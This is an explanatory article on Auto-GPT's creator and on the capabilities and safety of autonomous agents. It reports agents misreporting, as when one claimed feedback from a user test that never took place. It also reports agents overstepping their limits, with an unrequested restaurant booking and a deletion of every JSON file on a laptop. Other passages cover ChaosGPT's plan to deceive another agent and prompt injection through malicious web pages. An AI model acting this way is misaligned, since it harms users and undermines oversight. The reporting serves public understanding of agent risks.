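# Toran Bruce Richards on what autonomous AI agents can do and how safe they are

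## Who is Toran Bruce Richards, and what did he build?

Toran Bruce Richards is a software developer who founded and runs the company AutoGPT. He became known for Auto-GPT, a free program he released in March 2023. It let a language model (an AI system trained to predict text) work towards a goal in repeated steps instead of answering one request at a time. Software that uses a language model to choose and carry out a series of actions is now called an "autonomous agent", and Auto-GPT was one of the first to reach a wide audience. The hyphenated name refers to the 2023 program, while "AutoGPT" refers to the company and its later products. The main later product is the AutoGPT Platform, released in September 2024, which lets users build agents from connected blocks.

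People quote Richards's views on what agents can do, how dangerous they are and who should have them because he built an agent early. But the record of his views is small, and a good part of it is promotion.

### From games to language models

Richards gave the fullest account of his background in OpenUK's *A Fireside Chat* (2024), an interview with a British body that promotes open technology. He had planned to study astrophysics until he read a SpaceX post advising people who loved physics and computers to study games development rather than software engineering, because games rely on heavy mathematics for graphics and on physics for simulated worlds. He switched to games development and started university unable to program. A conference biography, AI Engineer's *Toran Bruce Richards*, adds that he graduated from Edinburgh Napier University in 2020 and that his early projects included a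 gravity simulation, Orbits: The Sandbox, and a virtual-reality game, Memory Thief.

He also ran Significant Gravitas, a small business that took video game technology to other industries. Fortune (2023) identified the Edinburgh firm from his LinkedIn page. He told OpenUK that its clients included governmental ecological centres and defence contractors, who wanted real-time simulation and visualisation. Richards placed the business after university, but ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023) says he had run the studio since 2018, so he may have started it as a student.

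Richards told OpenUK that the work was "at times fulfilling" but lacked the global impact he wanted. Around then OpenAI released Davinci, one of its early large language models, and he began building with it and with each new technique that followed. He wanted an AI that could "do things" rather than only predict the next word.

### The first version

Richards first announced the program as "EntrepreneurGPT" on 16 March 2023, days after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. He did so on Twitter, where he posted as @SigGravitas. Know Your Meme's *Auto-GPT* preserves the thread. He called the project an experiment to give GPT-4 autonomy and see whether it could thrive in business, and credited the idea to another Twitter user and to the tests in GPT-4's risk assessment. At first, Richards planned to act for the model himself, writing, "I will simply be its body." He would carry out very simple tasks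 but refuse anything on the scale of "Make a website homepage".

Two weeks later, the program could take on any task a user chose, according to a 30 March post reproduced by DirectIndustry (2023). Sources disagree about the release date. Know Your Meme dates the first version to 16 March, while Fortune reports that Richards uploaded the program on 30 March. His wording on 30 March, "Latest Demo of Auto-GPT", suggests that something had come before, but that is the usual date for the program under the name it kept.

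Richards has given different accounts of its origin. In April 2023 he told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that he had originally wanted an agent to email him daily AI news, and that while working on it he found existing models struggled with tasks that needed long-term planning. The source for these remarks is a Fast Company passage reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation. A year later, when OpenUK suggested he had created the program in a month, he said this was unfair because it was the culmination of many projects over a long period. These accounts can all be true, though the 2024 version is the grandest, and the posts from March 2023 read more like a developer experimenting.

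Andrej Karpathy, a well-known computer scientist, shared one of Richards's posts on 2 April, and the next day Auto-GPT was the top trending project on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. By 12 April more than 33,000 users had starred it, which is similar to bookmarking it. In Seattle, the investor Yohei Nakajima built a similar program, BabyAGI, at about the same time. Fortune noted that Nakajima's code was simpler but that his original version did not execute its responses. Auto-GPT did execute its responses, which was the part Richards cared about.

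### "Thoughts" chained into a "mind"

Richards explained the design to OpenUK by comparing it to thinking. A language model predicts one word after another until it has produced a passage of text, which he considered "a reasonable simulacrum" of a single thought. He said traditional programming techniques, "especially those used in games", could then chain such thoughts together into a "mind".

GPT-4 on its own took in text and returned text. It could not open a file or visit a website, and it kept nothing from one call to the next, so anyone who wanted a second reply that built on the first had to send the first one back with the new request. Auto-GPT used ordinary code to do this automatically. The code stored the goals and the history so far, ran commands on the computer, and assembled the text for each call to GPT-4, which then proposed the next step.

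Richards did not tell OpenUK which game techniques he meant, but the game loop is a likely candidate. In most video games, the program repeats a cycle many times a second, reading the player's input, updating its simulated world and drawing the result. Auto-GPT runs a similar loop, far more slowly, with a model's reply in place of the player's input.

The "thoughts" part of the analogy dates from 2023, when the project's README, the introductory document on its GitHub page, described a program that "chains together LLM 'thoughts'" to reach a goal ("LLM" is short for large language model). Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, a copy of version 0.2.2, preserves the text. "Mind" comes from the 2024 interview. The program needs only repeated calls to a model, a stored history and a way to run commands, so nothing in it depends on the word "mind".

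### How the program ran

A user first had to install Auto-GPT and connect it to a paid OpenAI account, because the program called OpenAI's models over the internet. After that, a run went like this:

1. The user describes the agent and sets its goals in plain English. Gizmodo's *Yo dawg, I heard you like AI…* gives the limit as five.
2. The program sends the goals to GPT-4. The model writes a plan and proposes a command, such as a web search or a change to a file.
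3. The program stops and waits for the user. Typing "y" authorises the command, "y -5" authorises five commands in a row, and "n" ends the run. The user can also type feedback for the model.
4. The program runs the authorised command.
5. The program puts the result into the next prompt, and the model proposes another command.

The pause for the user is step approval, which was the default; an optional setting called continuous mode removed it.

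A long run can produce more text than a model can take in at once, so Auto-GPT also kept a memory outside the model and retrieved what seemed relevant. By default, this memory was a file on the user's computer. Users could instead use a database such as Pinecone, which Fortune described as a kind of memory for GPT-4 that held documents and the model's earlier responses.

When a command failed, Auto-GPT put the error message into the next prompt, and the model could try something else. Motherboard wrote that the program turned a language model into an independent agent capable of "learning from its mistakes", but it learned only in this narrow sense. GPT-4 itself did not change, and the lessons usually did not carry over to the next run because Auto-GPT by default wiped its memory each time it started.

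Suppose a user told Auto-GPT to improve some code, test it, save its output and shut itself down. With a chatbot, the user would have had to paste the suggested code into a file, run it, and paste any error back into the chat. Auto-GPT's loop was useful because it handled these steps automatically.

With step approval on, a job like this would go roughly as follows. GPT-4 receives the instructions and proposes reading the file. The user types "y", and the program opens the file and adds the code to the next prompt. The model then proposes a revised version, which the program writes once the user approves. The next command runs the tests. If a test fails, the program sends the error back to the model, the model proposes a correction, and the program runs the tests again, perhaps several times. When they pass, the model proposes saving the output and then shutting down.

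That last instruction looks odd for a coding job, but the program keeps requesting the next command unless the model proposes stopping or the user quits. Coding also suits this design because a test passes or fails, which gives the model a definite result to respond to. Few business goals give such quick or clear feedback.

### The record, and who speaks in it

Richards's answers to Motherboard are the best evidence of what he thought when Auto-GPT came out, because they are his own words, given within days of the release. DirectIndustry and Fast Company both drew on the same interview, and Fast Company reported that Richards had not responded to its own request. Several articles quoting him that April may therefore rely on a single interview.

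Richards also wrote the @SigGravitas posts, which have exact dates but are short advertisements. In the one from 30 March, he promises a "fully autonomous AI", uses a money-bag emoji and points out that the program is free.

The README is good evidence of what the project told its users, but weaker evidence of Richards's personal opinion. Another 2023 copy from Significant Gravitas has the same description and list of limitations, so the wording was reasonably stable. ETCentric quoted the README's line about chained "thoughts" as something Richards "says on GitHub", and he may well have written it. But the project had more than 460 contributors by October 2023, and the README refers to its developer in the third person, and its disclaimer is on behalf of "the developers and contributors".

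Richards speaks for less than twenty seconds in *The Future of Work*, a talk at the AI Engineer Summit in October 2023 (Richards, Naihin and van der Leer 2023). In the transcript (Richards and Naihin, *The Future of Work*), he greets the audience, says he is excited to show what the team has been working on, and hands over to Silen Naihin, one of the company's founding AI engineers. Because the organisers list Richards first, the talk is the easiest item to misattribute to him.

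Naihin then made the claims that people are likely to repeat, including that the success rate on the team's benchmark was rising and that commercial agents must be 100% reliable. The transcript is machine-made and does not label its speakers (it renders Naihin's first name as "Selen" and later "Slam"), but the organisers' write-up attributes both claims to Naihin, and AI Engineer's biography also says Richards introduced the presentation. Another colleague spoke about the open-source community, and a third announced a $12 million investment from Redpoint Ventures. Because the company's founder opened the session, all this can fairly be treated as its public position in 2023, though none of it is a statement by Richards himself.

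The OpenUK interview is Richards's longest statement in his own voice, and the only one among these sources in which he explains his reasons at any length. The interview was friendly. OpenUK asked why the project was so popular and how important its open-source licence was, but none of the ten questions concerned failures, security or misuse. Richards may have left things out only because nobody asked about them.

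After that, less of the material is clearly in his own words. The company's author page, AutoGPT's *Toran Bruce Richards*, lists three articles under his name. Only the launch announcement, *Introducing the AutoGPT Platform* (Richards, 2024), also carries his byline on the article itself, and there he writes as "we", in the language of a product launch. The other two, *Introducing Agent Blocks* (AutoGPT, 2024) and a post about security (AutoGPT, 2025), carry the byline of the company's mascot, "Otto, Chief Automation Octopus". The security post names three staff members who attended the training it describes, and Richards is not among them. Both posts are better read as company statements, even though AI Engineer's biography credits the Agent Blocks approach to Richards personally.

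Web and news searches found no interviews with Richards or talks by him from 2025 or 2026. The searches did not cover his comments on GitHub, where he may well have discussed the project's design. The company, AutoGPT, has product guides for 2026 on its website. It now sells "a team of AI experts" for research, content, sales and operations, coordinated by Otto, which is now called "Head of AI".

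## What has Richards said agents can and cannot do?

Richards told Motherboard in April 2023 that existing models were weak at long-term planning and could not use feedback to refine their approach on their own. He built Auto-GPT to fix both weaknesses.

To help GPT-4 plan, Auto-GPT had it write out its thinking under set headings at every step. Avram Piltch, who tried the program that spring for Tom's Hardware, listed the headings in *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now* as thoughts, reasoning, plan and criticism. For feedback, Auto-GPT gave the model the result of each command, and the "criticism" heading prompted it to find fault with its own work. Most of the evidence from 2023 suggests that GPT-4 made poor use of both the chance to plan and the feedback.

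### What the README promised

The README made stronger claims than Richards had made to Motherboard. The opening lines of the April 2023 copy from Significant Gravitas say the program will "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set" and call it one of the first examples of GPT-4 "running fully autonomously".

Much further down, the same page lists three limitations. Auto-GPT was not a "polished application or product, just an experiment". It might not perform well in "complex, real-world business scenarios", and anyone who found that it did was asked to share their results. It was also "quite expensive to run", so users were advised to set spending limits with OpenAI.

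The business limitation stands out because the project had begun in March as EntrepreneurGPT, yet a month later it was asking users for an example of business success.

"Whatever goal you set" was a stretch, and so was "fully autonomously", because by default the program stopped for approval before each command. The one-line description on Significant Gravitas' GitHub page was more careful, and fair, in calling Auto-GPT an "attempt to make GPT-4 fully autonomous".

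### What users found

Some early users were pleased. Fortune reported in mid-April that people had used Auto-GPT to research new products and prepare for podcasts, and that several had used such agents to develop, test and debug software.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz looked for real accomplishments by AutoGPT the same month and found almost none (*On AutoGPT*, 2023). He wrote that it got distracted, confused or caught in loops, and left things half-finished. A few people found it useful for market research, but most of the good reports described things that GPT-4 or Bing's chatbot could do without it. He expected rapid improvement, and thought the looping would be "easy enough to fix".

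Piltch describes his test in the most detail. In his best session, he asked for a three-page website for a made-up web design company, including a privacy policy stating that the company did not collect or sell user data. The run took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps. It produced three pages, but the privacy policy listed the personal information the company might collect, and the home page advertised a team of experienced developers who did not exist.

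In another session Piltch asked for a Windows tutorial. GPT-4 wrote a draft and proposed trying it on a sample group of users. He approved this to see what would happen. About ten seconds later the model reported that it had refined the tutorial "based on the feedback received". No users had tried it, and the text had barely changed.

Piltch admitted that he had supplied few details about his company and that a human designer would have asked questions. He also wrote, incorrectly, that users could not intervene until the end. They could type feedback whenever the program asked for approval. But the privacy policy broke an explicit instruction, and a vague prompt does not explain the imaginary test group.

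The tutorial is directly relevant to what Richards told Motherboard. In a coding job, tests provide feedback, but when GPT-4 had nothing external to react to, it could make up the feedback and continue.

Loops had several likely causes. Xiao (2023), in *Auto-GPT Unmasked*, a post for the AI company Jina AI, blamed the small set of commands the program offered and GPT-4's weakness at breaking a problem into steps that those commands could carry out. *Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2023) attributes them to the chaining of thoughts itself, and adds that the agent could not detect when it was stuck or had strayed from its task. It proposes adding a second agent to supervise the first.

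Long tasks were much harder than short ones because the chance of making at least one mistake grows with each step. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task about 8% of the time. At 99% per step, it will still finish only about 60% of the time. Real agents do recover from some mistakes, so these figures are too low, but they show how much success depended on the ability to correct course.

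### What a run cost

In spring 2023 OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand tokens for text sent to GPT-4 and $0.06 per thousand for text it wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one.) Take a task of 50 steps, in which the program sends 7,000 tokens and gets back 500 each time:

- Text sent: 50 × 7,000 = 350,000 tokens, costing $10.50
- Text received: 50 × 500 = 25,000 tokens, costing $1.50
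- Total: $12.00

Most of the money went on sending text, because the user paid for GPT-4 to reread the goals and relevant history at every step.

Xiao made a similar estimate, assuming longer replies, and got $14.40. He considered 50 steps normal for a small task. Costs could be much lower with short prompts or with the older GPT-3.5, which users could also choose. Tom's Hardware estimated that a single request might cost a fraction of a penny.

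A stuck agent could become expensive. Xiao cited users whose agents were still looping after a whole night, and estimated that a GPT-4 call took about ten seconds. At 24 cents a step, eight hours of back-to-back calls would cost nearly $700. That is an upper bound, since running the commands also takes time, but it explains the README's advice about spending limits.

Xiao also complained that Auto-GPT could not save a solution for reuse. If a user paid $14.40 for it to work out how to find a Christmas recipe, they would have to pay for the whole process again to find a Thanksgiving recipe. With an ordinary program, they would only need to change one word.

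### The team's benchmark and an outside test

The developers themselves had trouble measuring progress. Silen Naihin told the AI Engineer Summit in October 2023 that at the start they were receiving a proposed code change every two hours and had no way to know which ones were good. So they built a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks scored by success rate, and ran it regularly.

Over August 2023, the agents' success rate on the benchmark rose from about 35% to 55%. In the transcript of Richards and Naihin's session, Naihin says the tests showed "we're on the brink of something special", but he also calls the data "very noisy" and "very messy" and says he would not put it in a research paper. He was right to be careful, because the results came from several open-source agents, according to the organisers' write-up of the session, and so don't measure Auto-GPT alone. Developers were also using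 the benchmark to guide their work, so some of the rise may reflect agents getting better at those particular tasks.

An outside test the next month was less encouraging. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) contains 466 questions that are conceptually simple for people but take several steps to answer. One asks for the enrolment figure of a particular acne trial, as listed on a US government health website. People got 92% right, while GPT-4 got 15% with suitable plugins that the researchers picked by hand.

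The paper also reports tests of Auto-GPT, which ran on GPT-4 and chose its own tools. Auto-GPT was slow and gave "disappointing results" on questions that took roughly five to ten steps. Even on the easiest questions, it did worse than GPT-4 without plugins.

This is the strongest evidence against the claims of 2023, because it compares the same model with and without the loop. The loop seems to have made GPT-4 worse on the easy questions. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the way Auto-GPT called GPT-4 might be the reason, and wanted a new evaluation. They tested only one version of the program, but one of them, Craig Swift, worked at AutoGPT, so the test was not the work of hostile outsiders.

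### His forecasts for 2024 and beyond

None of this made Richards noticeably more cautious. In his early 2024 interview with OpenUK, he predicted that agents would that year become "an indispensable part of the lives of individuals all over the world", doing people's digital chores. He compared the technology to "having a team in your pocket" that could do any kind of work, including programming, design, communication and research.

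He also made the much larger claim that AI could indirectly solve "almost every problem that humanity faces today, as it solves intelligence", but gave no date for this. The idea is that better intelligence leads to better technology for climate, energy, food and health. He placed AutoGPT's products at a stage before superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, so he was not claiming that his own agents could do this. Nothing that happened in 2024 could confirm or refute it. But the claim leaves out problems that persist for reasons other than a lack of technology, such as hunger where food is available but people cannot afford it.

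The forecast for 2024 was wrong. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), the safety report for the company's main new model that spring, describes 100 trials on tasks such as setting up an open-source language model on a rented server. GPT-4o often managed individual steps but never completed a full task, and OpenAI concluded that it could not "robustly take autonomous actions". These tasks were harder than most digital chores. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) tested more ordinary tasks and found that the better agent programs running on GPT-4o succeeded about half the time. The best of them, TaskWeaver, did well on files (75%) and data analysis (67%), but unstructured web tasks were harder, and many everyday chores happen on the web.

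Agents did make commercial progress in 2024. *LangChain's Harrison Chase on Building the Orchestration Layer for AI Agents*, a podcast from the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, describes a "quiet" period after Auto-GPT, followed by a wave of products, including a customer-support agent at the payments company Klarna and the coding agent Devin. But these were tools for businesses and programmers, not yet an indispensable part of daily life for people around the world.

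At the end of the year, *Case study* (Richards, 2024), another OpenUK publication, made a similar concession. It calls AutoGPT "an indispensable tool for users worldwide", but acknowledges in the same passage that few organisations had turned agents into "practical, scalable systems". The piece carries Richards's byline but describes him in the third person, so he may not have written all of it.

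The forecast looks better as of late 2026, at least for programming. On the GAIA questions, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a score of about 65% for the best agent tested, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The test used only the 165 public questions, so the comparison with 2023 is rough, but the improvement is large. An agent using a cheaper model scored almost as well for about 74 cents a question.

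Agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Richards's phrase "team in your pocket" was premature, but it has become a reasonable description for that kind of work. Much of the improvement came from better language models. Piltch wrote in 2023 that agents would improve if the models did.

### From one loop to connected blocks

By the time those models arrived, Richards's company had changed its agent design. In October 2023 Naihin had said the goal was "a generalist agent". In September 2024 Richards launched the AutoGPT Platform, and in the announcement he defined an agent as "essentially an automated workflow that you design". The user builds the workflow from blocks, each of which "performs a single action", according to AutoGPT's documentation. A block might connect to an email service, process data, call a language model, or choose between two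 paths based on a condition.

One use Richards suggested was turning interesting Reddit discussions into short videos. In Auto-GPT, a user would have entered that as a goal, and GPT-4 would have worked out the steps as it went. On the Platform, the user might connect one block that fetches discussions, a second that keeps only the popular ones, a third that uses a language model to write a script, and a fourth that makes the video.

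The model can still write a bad script, but it cannot spend the night researching Reddit. If the workflow calls the model once per video, that call costs 24 cents instead of $12 at the 2023 prices and prompt sizes above. The user can also reuse the workflow on a different topic, which answers Xiao's complaint about the recipes.

Richards wrote that "specific constraints" would "guarantee reliable and predictable task execution", without saying what they were. The fixed order of blocks is presumably a large part of what he meant. "Guarantee" is too strong, because fixing the order of the steps does not make a model's output true. A drawback of a predictable, fixed workflow is that it cannot add a new step when something happens that the designer did not plan for.

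The word "agent" had also changed meaning. In 2023 it meant software in which a model chose the actions. Richards said in the announcement that, under his 2024 definition, a workflow could count as an agent even if it contained no AI.

Two months later the company added Agent Blocks, which let users package a whole agent as a block inside another one. AutoGPT's post uses sales leads as its example, as Naihin had at the start of his 2023 talk. Naihin had imagined asking one agent for a finished spreadsheet, while the 2024 version splits the work among four. One collects the names of prospects, the next finds their email addresses, another writes personalised messages, and the last saves these as drafts. The company expected that users would eventually deal with a few top-level agents directing "hundreds or thousands" of specialists. The *Case study* from the end of 2024 repeats the idea, describing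 hundreds of agents working together "without human intervention".

Splitting the work lets a developer test and repair each part separately, but errors can still accumulate. If the second agent finds the wrong address, a well-written message from the third is no use. The post contains no test results, so only the design supports the company's claim of "increased reliability".

Richards did not say in the launch announcement that the first design had failed, though readers might infer it from the change. The nearest thing to an admission is in the Agent Blocks post, a company statement, which describes agents "including the original AutoGPT" as "ultimately limited by the need to be a generalist". The company may also have had a commercial motive, since businesses will pay for software that does the same thing every time. Either way, the 2023 results would have given it good reason to change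 course.

The change was temporary, or at least incomplete. In mid-2026 AutoGPT's website still offered a canvas with "full block-by-block control", but it also invited customers to choose an outcome, give an AI "expert" the context and access it needed, and review the results. This second option is much closer to how people used Auto-GPT in 2023.

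## What has Richards said about the risks of agents and the need for human approval?

In April 2023 Richards told Motherboard that people should supervise agents to keep them within legal and ethical limits, protect privacy and security, and guide them towards the result the user wants. The last reason is more about usefulness than danger, because an agent that invents feedback or gets stuck in a loop all night needs someone to correct it even when it can do no harm.

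### Approving each step

By default, Auto-GPT required users to approve each step, but they could also approve several commands at once. A user who typed "y -5" saw the first command and authorised the next four without seeing them. The README set no upper limit on the number.

Checking mattered more the longer a run went on. For a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, with errors that are independent (one mistake does not make another more likely), the chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is:

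0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

About 37% of runs finish without an error. If a user catches half the errors before approving each step, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.5%, and about 61% of runs finish without an error. If the user catches nine in ten errors, about 90% of runs do.

In practice, errors are not independent, because a model that misreads the task at step three will probably get later steps wrong too. The calculation also counts every error equally, although a poor web search costs a few cents and a deleted folder may be lost permanently. Requiring approval for a step is most useful when the action can't be undone.

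Human approval works only if the user pays attention. In *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (The New Atlantis, summer 2023), Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student, described spending a couple of hours with the program. He asked it to find a highly rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. Its to-do list included reserving a table with his email address, and he writes that it did so, although he hadn't asked for a booking. AgentGPT, a similar tool that runs in a web browser, gave him a list of restaurants and suggested a booking site.

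O'Dell learned about continuous mode only afterwards, so he was presumably using the default setting. In that case he must have authorised the booking himself, perhaps as part of a batch. GPT-4 may also have invented the booking, since he mentions no confirmation from the restaurant. Either way, he seems not to have known what he was approving. He deleted everything he had downloaded.

### Continuous mode and its warning

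A user could turn off step approval by adding "--continuous" to the command that started the program. The program then ran by itself until it finished or the user pressed Ctrl+C.

The README copy from Significant Gravitas marks continuous mode with a skull and a warning sign. It describes the mode as "NOT recommended" and "potentially dangerous", and says it might cause the agent to "run forever or carry out actions you would not usually authorize". It also recommends a virtual machine, a simulated computer kept separate from the user's own, for tasks that need high security.

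The page also undercuts its own warning. Much higher up, the instructions for Docker, software that runs programs in isolated containers, use continuous mode as an example of an optional setting. A container limits the damage an agent can do to the user's files, but it does not stop the agent from spending money or posting something online.

A disclaimer at the bottom requires users to accept all risks, including data loss and system failure. They must ensure that the agent's actions comply with the law and ethical standards, and they agree to cover the developers' legal costs if their use leads to a claim. Free software often comes with terms like these, but they made users formally responsible for solving the legal and ethical problems Richards raised with Motherboard.

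One objection is that a warning does not make a dangerous option safe. Comments to Fortune by Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, support this objection, though he did not discuss continuous mode specifically. Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, quotes him as saying that agents built on GPT could be much more powerful than language models alone, and that it was easy to imagine scenarios "where they would be difficult to control". Etzioni thought accidental bills were the most immediate risk, but he also considered agents a step towards systems that could act by themselves across the internet, and said their development "merits careful assessment". Kahn added that a careless request might lead an agent to buy things or make appointments the user did not intend.

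If Richards had left out continuous mode, he would have stopped only people who could not edit the code, because anyone else could download it and remove the approval step. Default limits would have been more useful than a warning, and the program now has at least one, which lets the agent open files only in its own workspace folder. Users can also choose to cap the number of steps in continuous mode. In 2026 AutoGPT's guide to the original agent still carries the 2023 warning almost word for word.

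### ChaosGPT

On 5 April 2023, six days after Richards released Auto-GPT, someone posted a video of it running in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT. According to The Quint, its five goals were to wipe out humanity, take over the world, spread chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever. The user also told it to act as a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. The user went ahead after the program displayed its warning about continuous mode.

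Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'* (2023) reports that the model then searched Google for the most destructive weapons available and selected the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961. It planned to tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons. Next, it started a second agent, running on GPT-3.5, to do more research.

The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it into ignoring its programming. When this failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. At the time of Vice's article, the run had produced two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

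Hawkins (2023), in *AI bot tweets out plan to ‘eliminate’ humanity*, attributes the failure to find allies to protections built into "OpenAI's base Auto-GPT programming". OpenAI did not make Auto-GPT, and Vice reports that the refusal came from the GPT-3.5 agent. Vice's account does not suggest that Auto-GPT had its own safeguard against such goals. The run was harmless mainly because the agent could do little besides search and tweet.

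As a test of the warning, ChaosGPT is fairly conclusive, since a user who wants destruction will not be put off by the word "dangerous". It is a poor test of step approval. This user would presumably have typed "y" every time, and approval protects users from an agent's mistakes without protecting anyone else from the users. (That problem has more to do with releasing such a program openly.)

The attempt to deceive the second agent matters more for ordinary users. The goals did not mention that agent, and the model generated the deception when the agent obstructed it. With step approval on, a user with a more normal goal would at least have had a chance to notice and refuse such a plan.

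Two web searches found no reply from Richards to the video. He may have responded on Twitter or on the project's Discord server, where one user posted the video with the comment "This is not funny".

### Naihin's safety remarks in October 2023

The team discussed safety at the AI Engineer Summit that October, but the remarks were Silen Naihin's, not Richards's.

In the transcript of his session with Richards, Naihin starts with prompt injection, which happens when an agent visits a web page containing malicious text and the model mistakes the text for an instruction. For example, the text could be a command to send the user's files to a stranger. Naihin said this problem "will always be there".

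His second category was "innocently malicious" behaviour, in which an agent does harm while attempting a legitimate task. Someone had asked an open-source agent to delete all the JSON files (a common data format) in one folder, and it deleted every JSON file on the laptop. The slide named the agent as OpenInterpreter, not Auto-GPT, according to the organisers' write-up of Richards and Naihin's session, although Auto-GPT could have made the same mistake.

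Requiring approval for each step partly helps with both problems. If a command looks strange after the agent visits a malicious page, the user can refuse it. To prevent the deletion, the user would have had to notice that the command covered the whole laptop, which anyone who does not read code could easily miss.

Naihin argued that agents will need "root access", meaning full control of the computer, to do what people can do. He also said that commercial use requires a 100% success rate, not 99%, because a single bad email could lose a contract.

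That standard is very hard to meet. To finish even 99% of 100-step tasks without an error, the model would have to get each step right about 99.99% of the time, or make roughly one error in 10,000 steps. No language model is right every time, so a company that took the 100% target literally would need another check on important actions. Naihin said the team was working on a research paper about some of these problems, but he did not present a solution.

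### From "express authorisation" to "run indefinitely"

Early in 2024, Richards described user approval as part of how AutoGPT worked. He told OpenUK that it observes its environment, plans, reflects, and then carries out actions "with the user's express authorisation". This remark, made in brackets, is his clearest statement on the subject, but it doesn't mention continuous mode.

By September, Richards was advertising cloud-based assistants that "run indefinitely" and AI that works "independently under your control" in his announcement of the AutoGPT Platform. Running forever had been one of the dangers in the 2023 README, but he was now presenting something close to it as a selling point.

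In continuous mode, GPT-4 kept choosing new commands, and the user paid for each call. An agent on the Platform, by contrast, could sit idle for most of the day until a trigger, such as a new email, and then follow steps the user had laid out in advance. Richards offered control through constraints set before the run and through monitoring tools, and the announcement does not mention approval of individual actions.

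Richards's year-end case study went further, describing hundreds of agents working "without human intervention". That phrase is hard to reconcile with "express authorisation", which OpenUK had published in the same year. But it describes an ambition rather than a product on sale, and the wording may not be his own. His AI Engineer biography, written by the conference organisers, summarises his view more cautiously, as agents that "remain configurable and supervised".

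Human approval later returned to the Platform as an option. Release notes from AutoGPT (2025) list a "Human In The Loop" block with a review workflow, which lets a designer add a human check at a chosen point. They also list a workflow-wide "Safe Mode" switch for these blocks. The notes are dated January 2025 but are probably from late 2025, since their change numbers are just below those in the January 2026 notes.

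The January release notes from AutoGPT (2026) describe a redesigned review screen and a new "agent mode" in which a model uses tools in "autonomous" loops, so the release both improved human review and gave the model more freedom. The notes credit both features to the developer who had added the review block, and do not mention Richards.

By November 2026, AutoGPT was telling customers on its website to "make the work routine" once they had reviewed an expert's results. On the evidence so far, the company still believes users should have control, but has mostly changed when they exercise it. Users approved each command in 2023, whereas now they set limits and permissions before a run, check the work afterward, and approve actions during the run if someone has asked for that.

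Richards was promoting "fully autonomous AI" from the start, so his position did not completely reverse. The README recommended approving each step while the project worked towards agents that would not need approval.

The safety of the newer arrangement depends on how much the user knows in advance. A user who builds a workflow from blocks has seen every step, even if a model fills in the content, whereas one who gives an expert access to a Gmail account doesn't know exactly what the expert will do with it.

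Reviewing results works well for drafts but badly for actions that cannot be reversed. The website lists an integration for Aave, a cryptocurrency lending service, that prepares "unsigned transactions", so someone still has to sign before any money moves. Another integration provides a Stripe wallet "for agent payments". If an agent can pay without asking first, the user may discover a mistake only when reviewing what it bought.

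### The 2025 security post

The company's most detailed statement about security is an August 2025 blog post. AutoGPT's author page for Richards lists the post as his, but the post itself carries Otto's byline. Copies of both pages from June 2026 show this conflict, so it doesn't come from comparing an old page with a newer one.

According to AutoGPT's post, the company made several security changes after three of its staff attended GitHub's Secure Open Source Fund programme that March. It had found that its security policies were not ready for the most serious reports from outside researchers, and it rewrote them. It also set up automatic scans of its code for known vulnerabilities. GitHub's security team helped it fix flaws in its automated workflows that could have let intruders in, and the company listed more than 20 further tasks.

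The post deals with attackers who exploit flaws in the software. It describes security as a "prerequisite for safe, trustworthy innovation" and includes a warning that attackers could exploit a vulnerability in tools like AutoGPT "at a massive scale". But an agent can still delete the wrong files when the program running it is perfectly secure, and the post contains nothing specific on malicious web pages or human approval, the problems Naihin and Richards had raised in 2023.

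### The case against full autonomy

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that nobody should build fully autonomous agents, which they define as systems that can write and run their own code "beyond predefined constraints". They prefer semi-autonomous systems, in which people keep some control.

The paper sorts agents into five levels according to what the model decides. At the first level, the model's output has no effect on the program's next step. At the second, the model chooses between paths, at the third it picks which tools to use, and at the fourth it controls whether the program continues. At the fifth, it creates and runs new code. Up to the fourth level, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for instance, block it from contacting third parties. An agent that writes its own code may create a security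 breach developers did not foresee.

Mitchell and colleagues examine 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy, and conclude that risks to people grow as users give up control. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people discovered the error by cross-checking other warning systems.

The argument relies on a review of research and products, not on measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. The authors accept that some benefits, such as efficiency, may increase with autonomy. They say they found "no clear benefit" from full autonomy, but a user who wants to leave an agent running overnight would probably disagree.

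Auto-GPT does not fit into a single level of this scheme. It could write and run code, which puts it at the top level, but it seems semi-autonomous when a person had to approve each action. In continuous mode, and without limits on its code, it was close to what the paper opposes.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, handles this case better because its levels depend on the user's role. It treats autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent can still have little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. Applied to AutoGPT's products, the levels look roughly like this:

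| Level | User's role | What the user does | Closest AutoGPT example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work and asks for help | None |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks | None |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives feedback while the agent leads | Auto-GPT with step approval |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on important actions | Platform workflow with human review |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with an emergency off-switch | Auto-GPT in continuous mode |

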